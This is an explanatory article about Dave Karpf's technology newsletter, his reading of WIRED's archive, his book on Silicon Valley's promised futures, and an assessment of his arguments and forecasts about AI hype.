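# The Future, Now and Then: Dave Karpf's newsletter on Silicon Valley's promised futures

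## The newsletter, its author and its place among AI skeptics

*The Future, Now and Then* is a newsletter about technology, politics and the history of predictions about the digital future. Dave Karpf, a political scientist at George Washington University, started it on the publishing platform Substack in June 2021 and moved it to Beehiiv, a rival, in March 2026. It has a little over 10,000 readers. His main target is techno-optimism, the belief that technological change is speeding up, that it is good on balance, and that governments should mostly leave it alone. Karpf thinks that Silicon Valley has made much the same promises for thirty years, and that the people making them have grown rich and powerful whether or not the promises came true.

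Many of Silicon Valley's current promises concern AI, so Karpf has become a voice in the argument over AI hype. He is a slightly unusual one, because his training is in American politics and most of what he publishes is not about AI.

### An activist who studies technology

Karpf came to technology through environmental campaigning. He joined the Sierra Club, one of the oldest environmental organizations in the United States, on his sixteenth birthday. His candidate page on the Club's website, *David Karpf*, says he was national director of its student arm in 1999–2000, vice president for trainings, and then a member of the national board from 2004 to 2010. He rejoined the board in May 2024, according to *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*, his November 2025 post defending the Club against a critical *New York Times* article. The Sierra Club's *Board of Directors*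 page lists his term as ending in 2027.

Karpf's first two books are about how activists use the internet. *The MoveOn Effect* covers groups like MoveOn.org, which organized American progressives online, and *Analytic Activism* (2016) covers campaigners who test their messages on the public instead of arguing over them. In a self-interview in the newsletter, Karpf traces both books to his own mistakes. When he met the head of MoveOn at a conference in 1999, he thought digital petitions were a bit silly, but by 2003 the group was helping to bring out huge crowds against the Iraq war. Years later, at another conference, he watched two colleagues start arguing over an advertisement. He expected the argument to last forever, but they ended it by agreeing to run a test. He had just sent his publisher a manuscript that didn't mention testing.

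Karpf's third book grew out of an idea he had around 2011, to teach a class from back issues of *WIRED*, the magazine that covered the digital boom from 1993 on. He shelved the idea as too weird for someone without tenure. By 2017 he had tenure, Donald Trump was president, and studying the past appealed to him as a refuge because, as he put it, history doesn't change. An editor at *WIRED* pointed out that the magazine's 25th anniversary was coming, so Karpf spent six weeks of the summer of 2018 in the university library reading the whole run, and wrote up the result for the October issue. He calls this reading, which he later repeated more slowly, the WIRED archive project.

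Karpf has been unusually open about whether he is the right person to write about this subject. In his self-interview, his "gnawing self-doubt" listed the relevant fields (history, anthropology, sociology, science and technology studies, human-computer interaction, engineering, computer science) and pointed out that he had trained in none of them. He agreed, but answered that his corner of political science is close to history and that he had read about 120 books to catch up, with another 20 or 30 to go before he could stop worrying about embarrassing himself. He also allowed that he might be wrecking his career.

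Karpf is working near his own field when he writes about how companies win over investors, reporters and regulators, but his claims about what an AI model can or cannot do are those of an interested outsider, and readers should weigh them as such. Experts do not review the essays before they appear. Karpf says that he mostly no longer bothers with peer-reviewed articles, which he finds too slow for the kind of contribution he wants to make, and that he has mixed feelings about this.

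### From now and then to once a week

The title started as a joke at his own expense. In a post marking the newsletter's fifth anniversary, in June 2026, Karpf explained that he had expected to write about tech futurism (the future, now), his *WIRED* research (the future, then) and current politics (now), and to do so only now and then. For a year, he did write only now and then. He had outlines for a dozen essays, all meant as building blocks for the book, but couldn't finish any of them. He did discuss the ideas in June 2022, when Hendrix (2022) interviewed him for *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley* about the industry's near monopoly on visions of the technological future. In July 2022, angry with himself over missed deadlines, he made a rule to write something every week.

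He has more or less kept to it. *2024 in review* (Karpf, 2024) counts 55 posts for that year, and *2025 in review* (Karpf, 2025) counts 43 for the next, when he took breaks to work on the manuscript. The posts also got shorter. In 2022 and 2023 he would spend several days a week on essays of 2,500 to 3,500 words, many of them early versions of arguments in the book. By 2025 he typically wrote 1,000 or 1,500 words in one sitting, in response to the news. The older essays are probably the best place to start for his considered arguments.

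Karpf calls the newsletter a blog with an email list, or a weekly opinion column. It covers a wide range of subjects. His most-read post of 2024 was about playing Elon Musk's favorite video game, and that year's top five also included a piece on university administrators and one written the morning after the presidential election. A comparison of the AI boom with Enron topped the 2025 list, which also included a defense of the Sierra Club and two book reviews, one of them of Balaji Srinivasan's *The Network State*, which he considers the worst book he has ever read. Karpf's lists of archived posts include 46 from mid-August 2025 to late June 2026. About eight of them have AI, an AI product or data centers in the title or subtitle. Subjects of the rest include the Supreme Court, cryptocurrency, gambling, Jeff Bezos's *Washington Post* and the death of Karpf's dog.

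The newsletter gained readers quickly once Karpf was writing weekly, and then it stopped gaining them. The figures for readers added are approximations he gave in the anniversary post, and the totals are simple sums.

| June to June | Readers added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 500 | 500 |
| 2022–23 | 3,600 | 4,100 |
| 2023–24 | 3,000 | 7,100 |
| 2024–25 | 3,500 | 10,600 |
| 2025–26 | 700 | 11,300 |

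### Leaving Substack

Karpf's quarrel with Substack began in December 2023, when he helped draft an open letter in which a group of its writers asked the founders why the company was hosting Nazi newsletters and making money from them. He published the letter on 14 December and returned to the subject twice more that month. The company said it would keep the newsletters. Molly White, who writes the technology newsletter *Citation Needed*, reported co-founder Hamish McKenzie's argument that hosting such ideas exposes them to open discourse. White moved her newsletter elsewhere, while Karpf stayed on Substack for another two years.

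Gambling finally prompted Karpf to leave Substack. In February 2026 the company expanded a partnership with Polymarket, a site where people bet on the outcome of events. According to The A.V. Club's *Substack to make it easier than ever to gamble on anything*, the deal gave writers built-in tools for sharing and discussing Polymarket's odds in their newsletters. Only days before, Karpf had published a post against Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi, arguing that gambling should be like cigarettes, legal but hard to get. Tedium's *Betting Against Substack* (2026) quotes him calling the partnership "noxious for society and particularly toxic for writers". He announced on 20 February that he was leaving, and on 3 March that he had left. In *The Future Now and Then, now on Beehiiv*, he told readers that Substack's direction no longer suited the sort of writing he wanted to do.

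Karpf also acknowledges a less principled factor. Substack recommends newsletters to its users, and he knew he would lose readers by leaving, but his growth had already slowed around March 2025, so he had less to lose. On Substack, he lost about 20 subscribers with each post and usually gained more than 20 new ones. On Beehiiv, he still loses about 20 per post but gains only two to six. At a post a week, that is a net loss of 700 to 900 readers a year, more than the newsletter gained in its last year of growth. Several dozen people have begun paying, enough to cover his costs.

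He suspects that the open web is dying, as chatbots and AI search replace the links that used to send people to independent sites. That may be part of the explanation, and it would account for a slowdown that began a year before the move, but it explains less well why sign-ups dropped as soon as he changed platforms. He notes that the abandoned Substack page now has almost 500 more subscribers than the live newsletter. He published 18 posts between the move and the anniversary, and at his own rate of subscriber loss per post, they account for perhaps 300 of that difference. Some of the rest may be people who are still signing up on Substack, where nothing new appears. If so, the simpler explanation is the one he gave before he left, that Substack was bringing him new readers in a way that Beehiiv doesn't.

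### *Vaporware, Inc.*

Karpf did this work for a book that W. W. Norton will publish on 12 January 2027. *PRE-ORDER* (Karpf, 2026) gives its full title as *Vaporware, Inc.: How Silicon Valley Sells the Future to Control the Present*. "Vaporware" is an old industry word for software that a company announces and never delivers. NetGalley's *Vaporware, Inc.* listing gives the book's length as 256 pages. According to the publisher's summary there, Karpf argues that for thirty years techno-optimists have promised dramatic innovation so long as the public, journalists and regulators keep out of the way, and that the results have been great for Silicon Valley but not for everyone else.

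In an interview with his friend Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, Karpf said he first planned the book as a study of professional futurists, the successors to the bestselling 1970s writer Alvin Toffler. He dropped that plan because the industry has more or less vanished and billionaires now make the predictions themselves. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and Karpf decided that the book had to answer it. He told Riley (2026), in *Back to the Futurity*, that the old magazines are "receipts" for the claim that Andreessen's ideas are neither new nor borne out.

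Early reviews of *Vaporware, Inc.* are warm, but nearly all the praise in circulation comes from excerpts that Karpf chose while asking people to order the book. In *New Flaming Hydra Essay, plus some early Vaporware reviews*, Karpf (2026) quotes *Kirkus* calling it an "unsparing critique" and *Publishers Weekly* calling it a "razor-sharp treatise". His favorite review is by Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of educational technology, who enjoyed the jokes. The one-line summary on the book's Kirkus Reviews page is neutral and describes tech leaders conjuring a digital future that is "always arriving, always at a critical inflection point".

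Adam Becker, Brian Merchant, danah boyd, Margaret O'Mara, Tim O'Reilly and Henry Farrell have all written blurbs for Karpf's book. The blurbs show that he has standing among people who write about the industry, but publishers gather them to sell books, and they are not evidence that he is right. A hostile reader who had read the book would be more informative than any of them.

Karpf finished the core of the manuscript in January 2026, when AI's effect on programming was only just becoming visible, as he told Riley that November. Since then AI has impressed mathematicians as well, and he admitted that the systems keep passing tests in ways that would have surprised him a year or two earlier. He now says there is "some real substance there", inside what he still considers a financial bubble. In its copy, Norton says that the industry's bold visions "have amounted to little more than vaporware".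 For AI, that is a stronger claim than Karpf was making by the end of 2026.

### What the skeptics disagree about

People called AI skeptics can believe quite different things. A useful way to sort them is by what each one mainly disputes.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is skeptical mainly of the technology. His *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) also discusses politics and regulation at length, but he is best known for arguing that the large language models behind today's chatbots are fundamentally unreliable and that making them bigger will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though companies have used several definitions. This kind of skepticism leads to predictions that a new model can disprove, and developments over the last year have weakened the case for it.

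The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru focus on the harm AI is already causing. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, a colleague of Gebru's, describe the damage to workers, artists and public services, and treat talk of thinking machines as a sales technique that distracts from it. This argument depends much less on how capable the technology becomes, because a system that unfairly denies someone a benefit does harm however capable its successors are.

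Other skeptics criticize the beliefs of the people building AI. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Becker criticizes the billionaires' hopes of escaping death, settling space and growing without limit, which he argues have more to do with oligarchic power than with preparing for the future. Karpf is close to this group in temperament and shares its low opinion of longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a key moral priority.

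Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, differ most from the others. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did. But they argue that large effects on society should take decades, even where the methods improve fast, because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. This view is compatible with accepting every benchmark result.

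Karpf's own contribution is the record of earlier predictions. Other critics also say that AI forecasts are really aimed at investors. According to Kirkus Reviews, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow makes this argument in his June 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. Karpf can compare such a forecast with its equivalents from 1995 or 2008 and ask who gained from those. This gives him two claims that are easily confused. The first is that grand promises about technology tend to fail. The second is that the people who make them gain money and freedom from regulation before anyone can tell whether the promises will fail. An AI that did everything its makers say would be a serious counterexample to the first claim but would barely weaken the second.

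## The argument from WIRED's archive: promises repeat, and they pay

Karpf draws most of his evidence for both claims from old magazines. *WIRED* is a useful source because it gave plenty of space to the people who were most certain about where technology was heading. In 2018, he read 25 years of it in six weeks.

### Reading every issue

*What I'm looking for in the WIRED back catalog* describes Karpf's method, which anyone could copy, though he admits most people wouldn't bother. He reads the issues in order, takes notes, and stops now and then to look for themes. He also collects every feature on particular subjects, such as dating, music or virtual reality, and reads those in order. In a slower second reading, he also counted the pages and advertisements in each issue. He planned to finish that reading in 2023, but late that year he commented that he had just finished 1998. His 2022 claims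 about WIRED in the 2010s therefore rested on the first, quicker reading.

Some predictions turn up in every decade. *WIRED* included virtual reality in the digital revolution it announced in 1993, and returned to it with features on the Oculus headset in 2014 and a secretive startup called Magic Leap in 2016. By early 2023, Karpf was joking that the metaverse (a shared virtual world that people would enter through such headsets) had been about five years away for almost nine years. Predictions of the death of old media also recur. In 1993 the novelist Michael Crichton predicted that American mass media would be dead within ten years, because people would go online and pay for accurate information instead. Writers predicted the end of television throughout the 1990s, but in April 2013 the magazine ran a cover story on how good television had become. In January 2014 another cover story predicted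 that wearable technology would be as big as the smartphone.

Karpf is also interested in what the magazine left out. *WIRED* missed the protests in Seattle in late November 1999, when tens of thousands of environmentalists, trade unionists, religious activists and others gathered where the World Trade Organization was meeting, according to the University of Washington's *WTO Campaign* page. That same year, *WIRED*'s executive editor, Kevin Kelly, looked forward to "The Roaring Zeros", and Karpf recalls a monthly column boasting about how far the magazine's own index of 40 New Economy companies was beating the Dow. The writers expected computers and open markets to make everyone rich, and they overlooked a large crowd who didn't believe it. Karpf was running the Sierra Club's student arm at the time, which may be why he noticed the omission.

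Todd Lappin, an editor at *WIRED* in its early years, thinks Karpf overstates the hype. Commenting on a draft Karpf posted in 2023, he said the magazine's message was that technology would change everything, and that nobody claimed to know exactly how. He thought the message had been right, and that even the articles he had once cringed at had held up. One of those was "The Long Boom", a 1997 forecast of 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment. Karpf answered that Kelly, the founder Louis Rossetto and the writer Stewart Brand had all presented optimism as objectively correct, as well as useful. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf had already been taken aback by how many of the old optimists were still making predictions and saying they had been right all along. They can say so because "technology will change everything" is very hard to get wrong. Karpf is attacking a different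 prediction, that technology will make nearly everyone richer and freer.

A magazine records publicity as well as belief, and Karpf's account of early *WIRED* gives plenty of reason for caution. In 1994 it ran an admiring feature on a think tank, the Global Business Network, without telling readers that the think tank was an investor in the magazine. In 1996 Rossetto twice tried and failed to take the parent company public. The predictions got wilder after that, and Karpf wonders whether they reflected the culture of Silicon Valley or just a founder trying to keep his company. His comparison of staff lists suggests it was the culture, since about 90% of the editorial and creative staff stayed on when Condé Nast took over in 1998, and the magazine hardly changed. But those were also the peak years of the boom, when a new owner had little reason to tone down the predictions. Karpf's second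 claim depends only on what people in Silicon Valley promised, and publicity is very good evidence of that, though poor evidence of what they believed.

His first claim has a more serious problem, because a prediction keeps recurring only while it hasn't come true. Once most homes had broadband, nobody needed to promise it. A search for repeated promises will mostly find failures, however many other promises came true. Karpf's list of recommended articles includes some promises that came true. A 2001 article told readers they would get broadband, pay for it and like it, and he objects only to the last part. "The End of Code", from 2016, was about neural networks, and he called it a good precursor to the current breakthroughs in AI.

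Finding out how often such promises fail would require counting the successes too. The software engineer Dan Luu tried something closer to this, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checking those whose predictions were old enough to judge. Karpf deliberately avoids scoring predictions. The best-known work that does score them is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose experts kept telling him that the predictions he was marking wrong had been meant to do something else. Karpf thinks Tetlock should have listened, because futurists are trying to influence events, whether to get money or attention or to give a warning. Kelly made a similar point in Edge's *Predicting the Present, First Five Years of Wired* (2010), where he looked over quotations from *WIRED*'s first five years and remarked that predictions of the future are really predictions of the present.

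That is a good reason to ask who gains from a forecast. But it doesn't give Karpf a failure rate, so he can't say much about the odds that the next promise will come true. Skeptics have a poor record too. Quartz reviewed 25 predictions from about 1993 to 1997 and found that the people who were most spectacularly wrong tended to judge by what technology could do at the time, and didn't allow for how quickly its limits would change.

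### The slowdown of internet time

Karpf was most surprised in 2018 to find that the internet's rapid change had stopped somewhere between 2008 and 2010. In the 1990s, people in the industry talked about "internet time", the idea that the internet changes much faster than the rest of society. Their confidence came from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years while the price falls. Karpf thinks they were largely right for ten or fifteen years. Between 1993 and 1996, and again between 1996 and 1999, nearly everything changed: how people got online, what they did there, how it affected everybody else, and which companies were biggest. WIRED kept announcing big changes after they stopped happening. In 2010 it called 3D printing the next industrial revolution, but twelve years later Karpf still considered it a niche activity.

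As an example, he told Hendrix in June 2022 that the main companies of the 2012 internet were Apple, Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube (which Google owned) and Amazon, and that those of 2022 were the same companies plus TikTok. By contrast, three of the six on his 2012 list did not exist in 2002.

In 2012 Karpf published a paper on how to do social science in internet time. He observed that the internet was radically different from that of 2007 or 2002, and wrote that it would surely be radically different again by 2022. He now says that his 2012 self would have been shocked by how little had changed. He offers two explanations. Big companies such as Facebook had begun buying their rivals before the rivals could displace them, and no device since the iPhone had mattered as much to ordinary consumers. Antitrust enforcement could limit the takeovers, but it could do little about a shortage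 of inventions.

The slowdown matters to Karpf because internet time was also a political argument that officials shouldn't regulate the internet, since it changes too fast for them to understand. He concedes that this argument had some force in 2001, when any rule would have been out of date within two or three years, once Wi-Fi caught on. It is much weaker now that the companies are the same ones as a decade ago.

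The list is a crude measure. It covers only the biggest companies, the last of the four things that Karpf says were in flux in the 1990s. A company can also stay on the list while its business changes completely. Amazon became a giant in cloud computing over those years, and Apple now sells huge numbers of watches and wireless earphones, neither of which it sold in 2012. These changes fall well short of "as big as the smartphone", but they still matter. Everybody else was affected too. Karpf says that politics changed radically in the same decade and that digital technology accelerated the change, though he doesn't think it was the cause.

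Five months after the interview, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became the kind of new mass product that Karpf had said was missing. A list of the main internet companies for 2026 would have to include OpenAI. In June 2022 he had said that he didn't think there had been any major breakthroughs, although he rated AI as the most credible of the three futures then on offer, ahead of the metaverse and cryptocurrency. The slowdown between 2010 and 2022 still happened, but ChatGPT undermines the lesson he took from it, that people should look at the past decade before they talk about the next. He had looked at a decade of upheaval in 2012 and expected more, then looked at a quiet decade in 2022 and told people to think about fragility, not disruption. By his own dating, the upheaval was already over when he wrote in 2012, and the quiet period ended five months after the 2022 interview.

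Karpf hasn't denied that AI is new. His January 2024 essay *Silicon Valley runs on futurity* granted that the AI companies were producing something material that might one day have real value. But he thought that AI's main use to the industry, at least in 2023, didn't depend on whether it ever had that value.

### How a promised future pays

Karpf uses "futurity" to mean the promise of a coming technological future, seen as something companies sell in the present. He arrived at the idea through a puzzle about share prices. When technology stocks crashed in 2022, Amazon and Netflix lost about half their value and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost more than 80%. Karpf took this to mean investors had finally begun to judge these companies on their profits. In 2023, interest rates were high and the industry suffered one embarrassment after another. Commentators pronounced the metaverse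 dead, cryptocurrency bosses lost in court, and the self-driving company Cruise shut down its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Technology stocks rose despite all this. The only bright spot he could find was generative AI, which was losing money but gave the industry a story about limitless future revenue.

In his February 2025 essay *The Three Types of Money Behind Silicon Valley's Rise to Dominance*, Karpf explains how a story becomes money. He says the industry has lived on government contracts, on sales to customers, and on investment and speculation. He thinks it needs some of each, but that speculation is now far too big. He borrows from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a beauty contest in which each judge tries to pick the contestant that the other judges will pick. An investor in such a market doesn't have to believe that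 a company will build the future, only that other investors will believe it. Karpf considers Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman the masters of this game.

The resulting wealth exists on paper, but its owners can borrow real money against it by putting up their shares as collateral at a bank, without selling anything or paying capital gains tax. Founders can therefore profit from a promise even if the future it describes never comes, because they get the loan years before anyone can tell.

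Promises about the future also excuse the present. This is the main point of *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, Karpf's October 2023 reply to Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as mainly a political and economic tract, which defends infinite growth and libertarian capitalism and ends with a list of enemies. Karpf recognized its arguments from the *WIRED* of the 1990s. He allows that the optimists of those years had some excuse, because the Cold War had just ended and the internet was so young that people could judge it only by its potential. They said that technology would take care of the environment and that economic growth would benefit everyone. Thirty years later, Karpf points to the climate and to the widest wealth gap since the 1920s. He calls Andreessen's optimism a "shield" because Andreessen is asking the public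 to judge technology investors by their ambitions rather than their actions. Andreessen's own firm had spent the previous three years promoting cryptocurrency ventures, and ordinary investors had lost their savings in some of them.

If only pessimism stands between humanity and abundance, then regulators are in the way. The manifesto's enemies include risk management, tech ethics, and "trust and safety", the industry's name for the staff who deal with abuse on its platforms. Karpf replies that people can steer technology as well as promote or restrain it. AI will develop differently if the biggest profits are in weapons rather than laboratory science, or if governments require bias checks before they use a system. He calls this attitude technological pragmatism, a term he takes from the media scholar James Carey. It means asking how a technology works, how existing money and power will shape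 its use, and who can change that. He contrasts it with the role Andreessen leaves for the public, which is to "clap harder".

The reply is strongest on the shield and weaker as an account of what went wrong, because many things besides techno-optimism widened the wealth gap and warmed the planet. Karpf admits real progress in clean energy, which is about the best evidence for Andreessen's side. But Karpf can fairly answer that this progress owes a lot to government money, and that Silicon Valley itself grew out of public spending on the space race.

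The financial argument has problems with its numbers. Karpf says the 2023 recovery looked as though the crash had never happened, but of the eleven companies whose share prices he lists, only Apple, Microsoft and Uber ended 2023 above where they had started 2022. Netflix was still down 18% from the start of 2022, Tesla 38% and Lyft 66%. The biggest winner was Uber, which few people thought of as an AI company. Karpf treats futurity as a mood that lifts the whole industry, so he could account for Uber, but an explanation that fits any rise is difficult to test. Alternatively, investors may simply have panicked in 2022 and reconsidered in 2023, since Karpf notes that some of these companies were making huge profits even as their shares fell.

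His most striking example is Palantir, a software company that sells mainly to governments. Its shares were trading at around 600 times its yearly earnings, on revenue of $2.87 billion. Karpf concludes that the stock is 600 times the size of the actual company, and that it could fall about 600-fold if everyone tried to sell. This is a mistake, since sound companies also trade at many times a single year's earnings. He quotes the journalist Hamilton Nolan, who gives 40 as a typical multiple for big technology companies. At that multiple Palantir's shares would fall fifteenfold, which would still be a catastrophe for shareholders, so Karpf's basic point about Palantir survives. But he also says that most of the largest technology companies get their value primarily from "vibes". To support that, he would need to show that Apple and Alphabet are like Palantir, and by Nolan's figure they mostly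 aren't.

The claim about regulation is the hardest to establish. Karpf shows that technology executives have used the future as a reason for governments to leave them alone, and that American governments mostly have, but he doesn't show that the first caused the second. Lobbying and a deadlocked Congress might have produced the same result on their own. The European Union heard the same promises and passed strict laws on privacy and on the power of big platforms. So appeals to the future probably work best on officials already inclined to do nothing.

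### Karpf's own forecasts

Karpf makes predictions too, and the ones he made outside AI are now old enough to check.

Karpf judged the metaverse well. *Liner Notes* introduces his 2021 *WIRED* essay, "Virtual Reality Is the Rich White Kid of Technology", and he returned to the argument the following year. In *So how's the Metaverse going?*, he accuses the industry of a "Field of Dreams fallacy", after the film in which a farmer builds a baseball field and the players come. Virtual reality had been about to break through every year for a decade, and he suggested that perhaps people just didn't want it. Even believers in the technology concede that it has missed its predicted dates. In *Why VR/AR Gets Farther Away as It Comes Into Focus*, Ball recalls that in 2016 Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, expected powerful headsets to shrink to the size of sunglasses within five to seven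 years. Seven years later, Ball thought such headsets were still at least seven years away.

The best reply to Karpf is that he was looking at the wrong thing. The writer Wagner James Au defines the metaverse by its vast, shared, customizable worlds, and his definition doesn't require a headset. By that definition, platforms such as Roblox and Minecraft already have more than 500 million monthly users, according to Voices of VR's *Wagner James Au's Book "Making a Metaverse that Matters"*. Hendrix made a similar argument to Karpf in 2022, using the game Fortnite as an example. Karpf replied that Fortnite was mostly not 3D, and that the companies were spending billions to make millions. He was right about the product Meta was trying to sell, though he acknowledged that he might look like an idiot in ten years.

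Cryptocurrency is harder to score. In 2022 Karpf called blockchain, the shared database behind it, a solution in search of a problem, and said that Bitcoin and Ethereum both wasted absurd amounts of energy. Ethereum's developers changed its design that September and cut its energy use by more than 99%, so his complaint about Ethereum was out of date within three months. Bitcoin still uses as much power as a small country. Its price fell from about $47,700 to $16,600 during 2022, was back above $42,000 by the end of 2023, and passed $100,000 in December 2024. A reader who sold because of Karpf's doubts would have regretted it. But he doubted that the technology was useful, and under his theory of speculation the price of a useless thing can rise for years. A fairer test is whether people use cryptocurrency for anything besides betting. In January 2024 he said they did not. Since then the case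 for stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar that people use to send money abroad, has become harder to dismiss, and in 2025 Congress passed a law to regulate them.

The clear miss is Twitter. In March 2023, five months after Musk bought the company, Karpf predicted that it would be bankrupt within six months. It survived. Musk renamed it X, and in March 2025 his AI company, xAI, bought it with shares. Karpf had good reasons to think the business was struggling, but he forgot his own argument that a company can lose money for a long time if its owner has an enormous fortune in shares of other companies that promise the future. Karpf has since become more careful about dates. In February 2025, he wrote that he didn't know how or when the technology bubble as a whole would collapse, and that he wasn't convinced it would be soon.

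## Sam Altman, OpenAI and the case against AI hype

Karpf usually makes several claims about AI at once. He thinks that Sam Altman makes his forecasts to raise money and keep regulators away, that the technology does less than Altman promises, and that the investment boom resembles the one that collapsed in 2000. Each claim needs its own evidence, because Altman could be right about the technology even if he is promoting it to raise money, and investors could lose their savings even if it works well.

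### What Altman's forecasts are for

In early October 2024, OpenAI announced it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, although it was reportedly spending $7 billion a year. The week before, Altman had published "The Intelligence Age", which predicted that AI would fix the climate, help people settle space and discover all of physics. It said superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". Karpf connected the two events in an essay for *The Atlantic*, *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* (2024), and concluded that OpenAI's main product was stories. He had heard similar promises about the internet in the 1990s, nanotechnology in the 2000s, and cryptocurrency and robotics in the 2010s. Each time, promoters said they had basically solved the hard problems and only details remained. In his account, the technologies never quite work out as promised, but the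 promises keep regulators and the public from intervening while investors and entrepreneurs build empires.

The comparison groups the internet, cryptocurrency and nanotechnology, which turned out very differently. The internet transformed the economy, though many of the people who financed it went broke. Cryptocurrency made some people rich but hasn't found much of a use. Few people, if any, built large businesses on nanotechnology. The examples show that promoters of new technology tend to talk alike, but they don't show that the technology always disappoints, because the internet is a major exception.

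Karpf explained the mechanism better the following May, in *OpenAI has an unsubtle communications strategy* (2025). OpenAI needs years of other people's money before its products can pay for themselves. Most investors can't judge the technology, so they go by whether the future seems to be arriving. OpenAI therefore has to keep announcing exciting news, and the timing matters more than the substance. His example was OpenAI's purchase that week of io, a year-old hardware startup run by Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone. The price was $6.5 billion in stock, but OpenAI already owned 23% of the startup. Altman and Ive released a video almost ten minutes long and said they hoped to sell 100 million devices someday, but they didn't show a device.

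This is useful advice for reading the news. If OpenAI has to announce something every few weeks, another announcement is weak evidence of progress. But Karpf also says that a company living up to its technical ambitions wouldn't have needed the Ive deal. That doesn't follow, because his own account has OpenAI needing the publicity whether it is about to build the next generation of computing or about to collapse, so we can't tell from the publicity which is true.

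In August 2025 Altman told a group of journalists that AI was "for sure" in a bubble, and Transformer's *Bubbles can still change the world* reported that technology shares dipped that week. Karpf later argued that Altman meant other companies, and expected OpenAI to survive the crash as Amazon had survived the dot-com crash. That is probably right, though it suggests that Altman believes his own forecasts.

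Dylan Matthews gives the best reason for not dismissing such forecasts because of who makes them. In 2015, before OpenAI or the transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) existed, he warned in Vox that effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, was getting carried away with speculation about AI. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, Matthews says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. The people he had criticized disagreed about what would happen, but they were open to the idea that AI would be hugely important. Karpf could fairly point out that some of them have since made a lot of money from AI, but they held this view before there was much to sell.

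The part about regulators is harder to judge, because ordinary lobbying could explain the result here too. Karpf concedes that Altman has asked Congress for rules, but says that OpenAI's answer to any actual proposal is "no, not like that". A recent example was a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which OpenAI opposed and the governor vetoed a few days before the essay appeared. Besides promoting visions of the future, OpenAI fights these battles with a hard-nosed political operation under Chris Lehane, the subject of Transformer's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz have since written 16,000 words in *The New Yorker* on Altman's trustworthiness and, according to Lawfare, on how he sells OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as investors.

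### Good enough

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Karpf's *On Generative AI and Satisficing* set out his view of what generative AI tools were for. The economist Herbert Simon coined "satisfice" from "satisfy" and "suffice". It means to decide what would be good enough, search until you find it, and stop. Simon argued that this is often more rational than looking for the best option, because looking takes time. Karpf bought a grill this way, by reading one site's recommendations, checking another site, and making sure the local hardware store had it.

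Karpf expected ChatGPT to be "marvelous" for this kind of task and harmful for everything else. He saw it as a generator of clichés that would plan the same trip to Disney World everyone takes and write a sitcom script that was average at best. He didn't expect it to replace doctors or lawyers, and could think of few jobs that suited it less than diagnosing a potentially fatal disease. By the summer of 2025 he had settled on a comparison with the word processor. Another of his points depends less on how good the tools are. Owners, rather than doctors and journalists themselves, mostly decide what counts as good enough work, and they may know little about the product and care mainly about quick returns.

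He judged the technology's direction less well. In the *Atlantic* essay he said that for most people it seemed to have plateaued. He mentioned OpenAI's newest model, o1, only to quote Altman's admission that it was more impressive on first use than later. But o1 was OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and this approach led to much of the progress that followed.

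The next disappointment was GPT-5, in August 2025. Karpf thought it marked the end of what he called naive AI futurism, the story that with enough chips, power and data, companies will soon have machines that can solve all of physics and transform the world. In *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, he compared the model to Apple's Vision Pro headset, which was very impressive compared with its rivals but disappointing after a year of promises. GPT-5 still made things up, and it couldn't count the Bs in "blueberry". He insisted, in capital letters, that he was only holding it to the standard its boosters had set, which was fair.

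Karpf went further, though, and drew a graph. A curve that rises steeply may be the start of endless exponential growth or the lower half of an S that is about to flatten, and Karpf was sure it was an S. But if nobody can tell the two apart from the lower half, nobody can tell where the flattening will begin, and one dull release was thin evidence that it had begun. The S-curves he described also measure how many people adopt a product, whereas the forecasters he was attacking were talking about what the models could do.

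Progress since then has been very fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable had reached 41.3%. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. The best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, Fable had reached 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted the same month. Also in November, the Riemann hypothesis,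 a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859, was proved with AI.

These results overturn Karpf's view that GPT-5 was the start of the slowdown. They also show that "cliché generator" is wrong as a general description, because remixing what everyone already says can't prove the Riemann hypothesis. His remark about fatal diseases has held up poorly too. In October 2026 Microsoft AI reported, in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, that its system got 83% of very hard simulated cases right, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. And the word processor never did a freelancer's job unaided. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu, who had found most futurists' predictions wrong, takes what he considers the boring position that people who say something can never happen, when it is already happening, are probably wrong.

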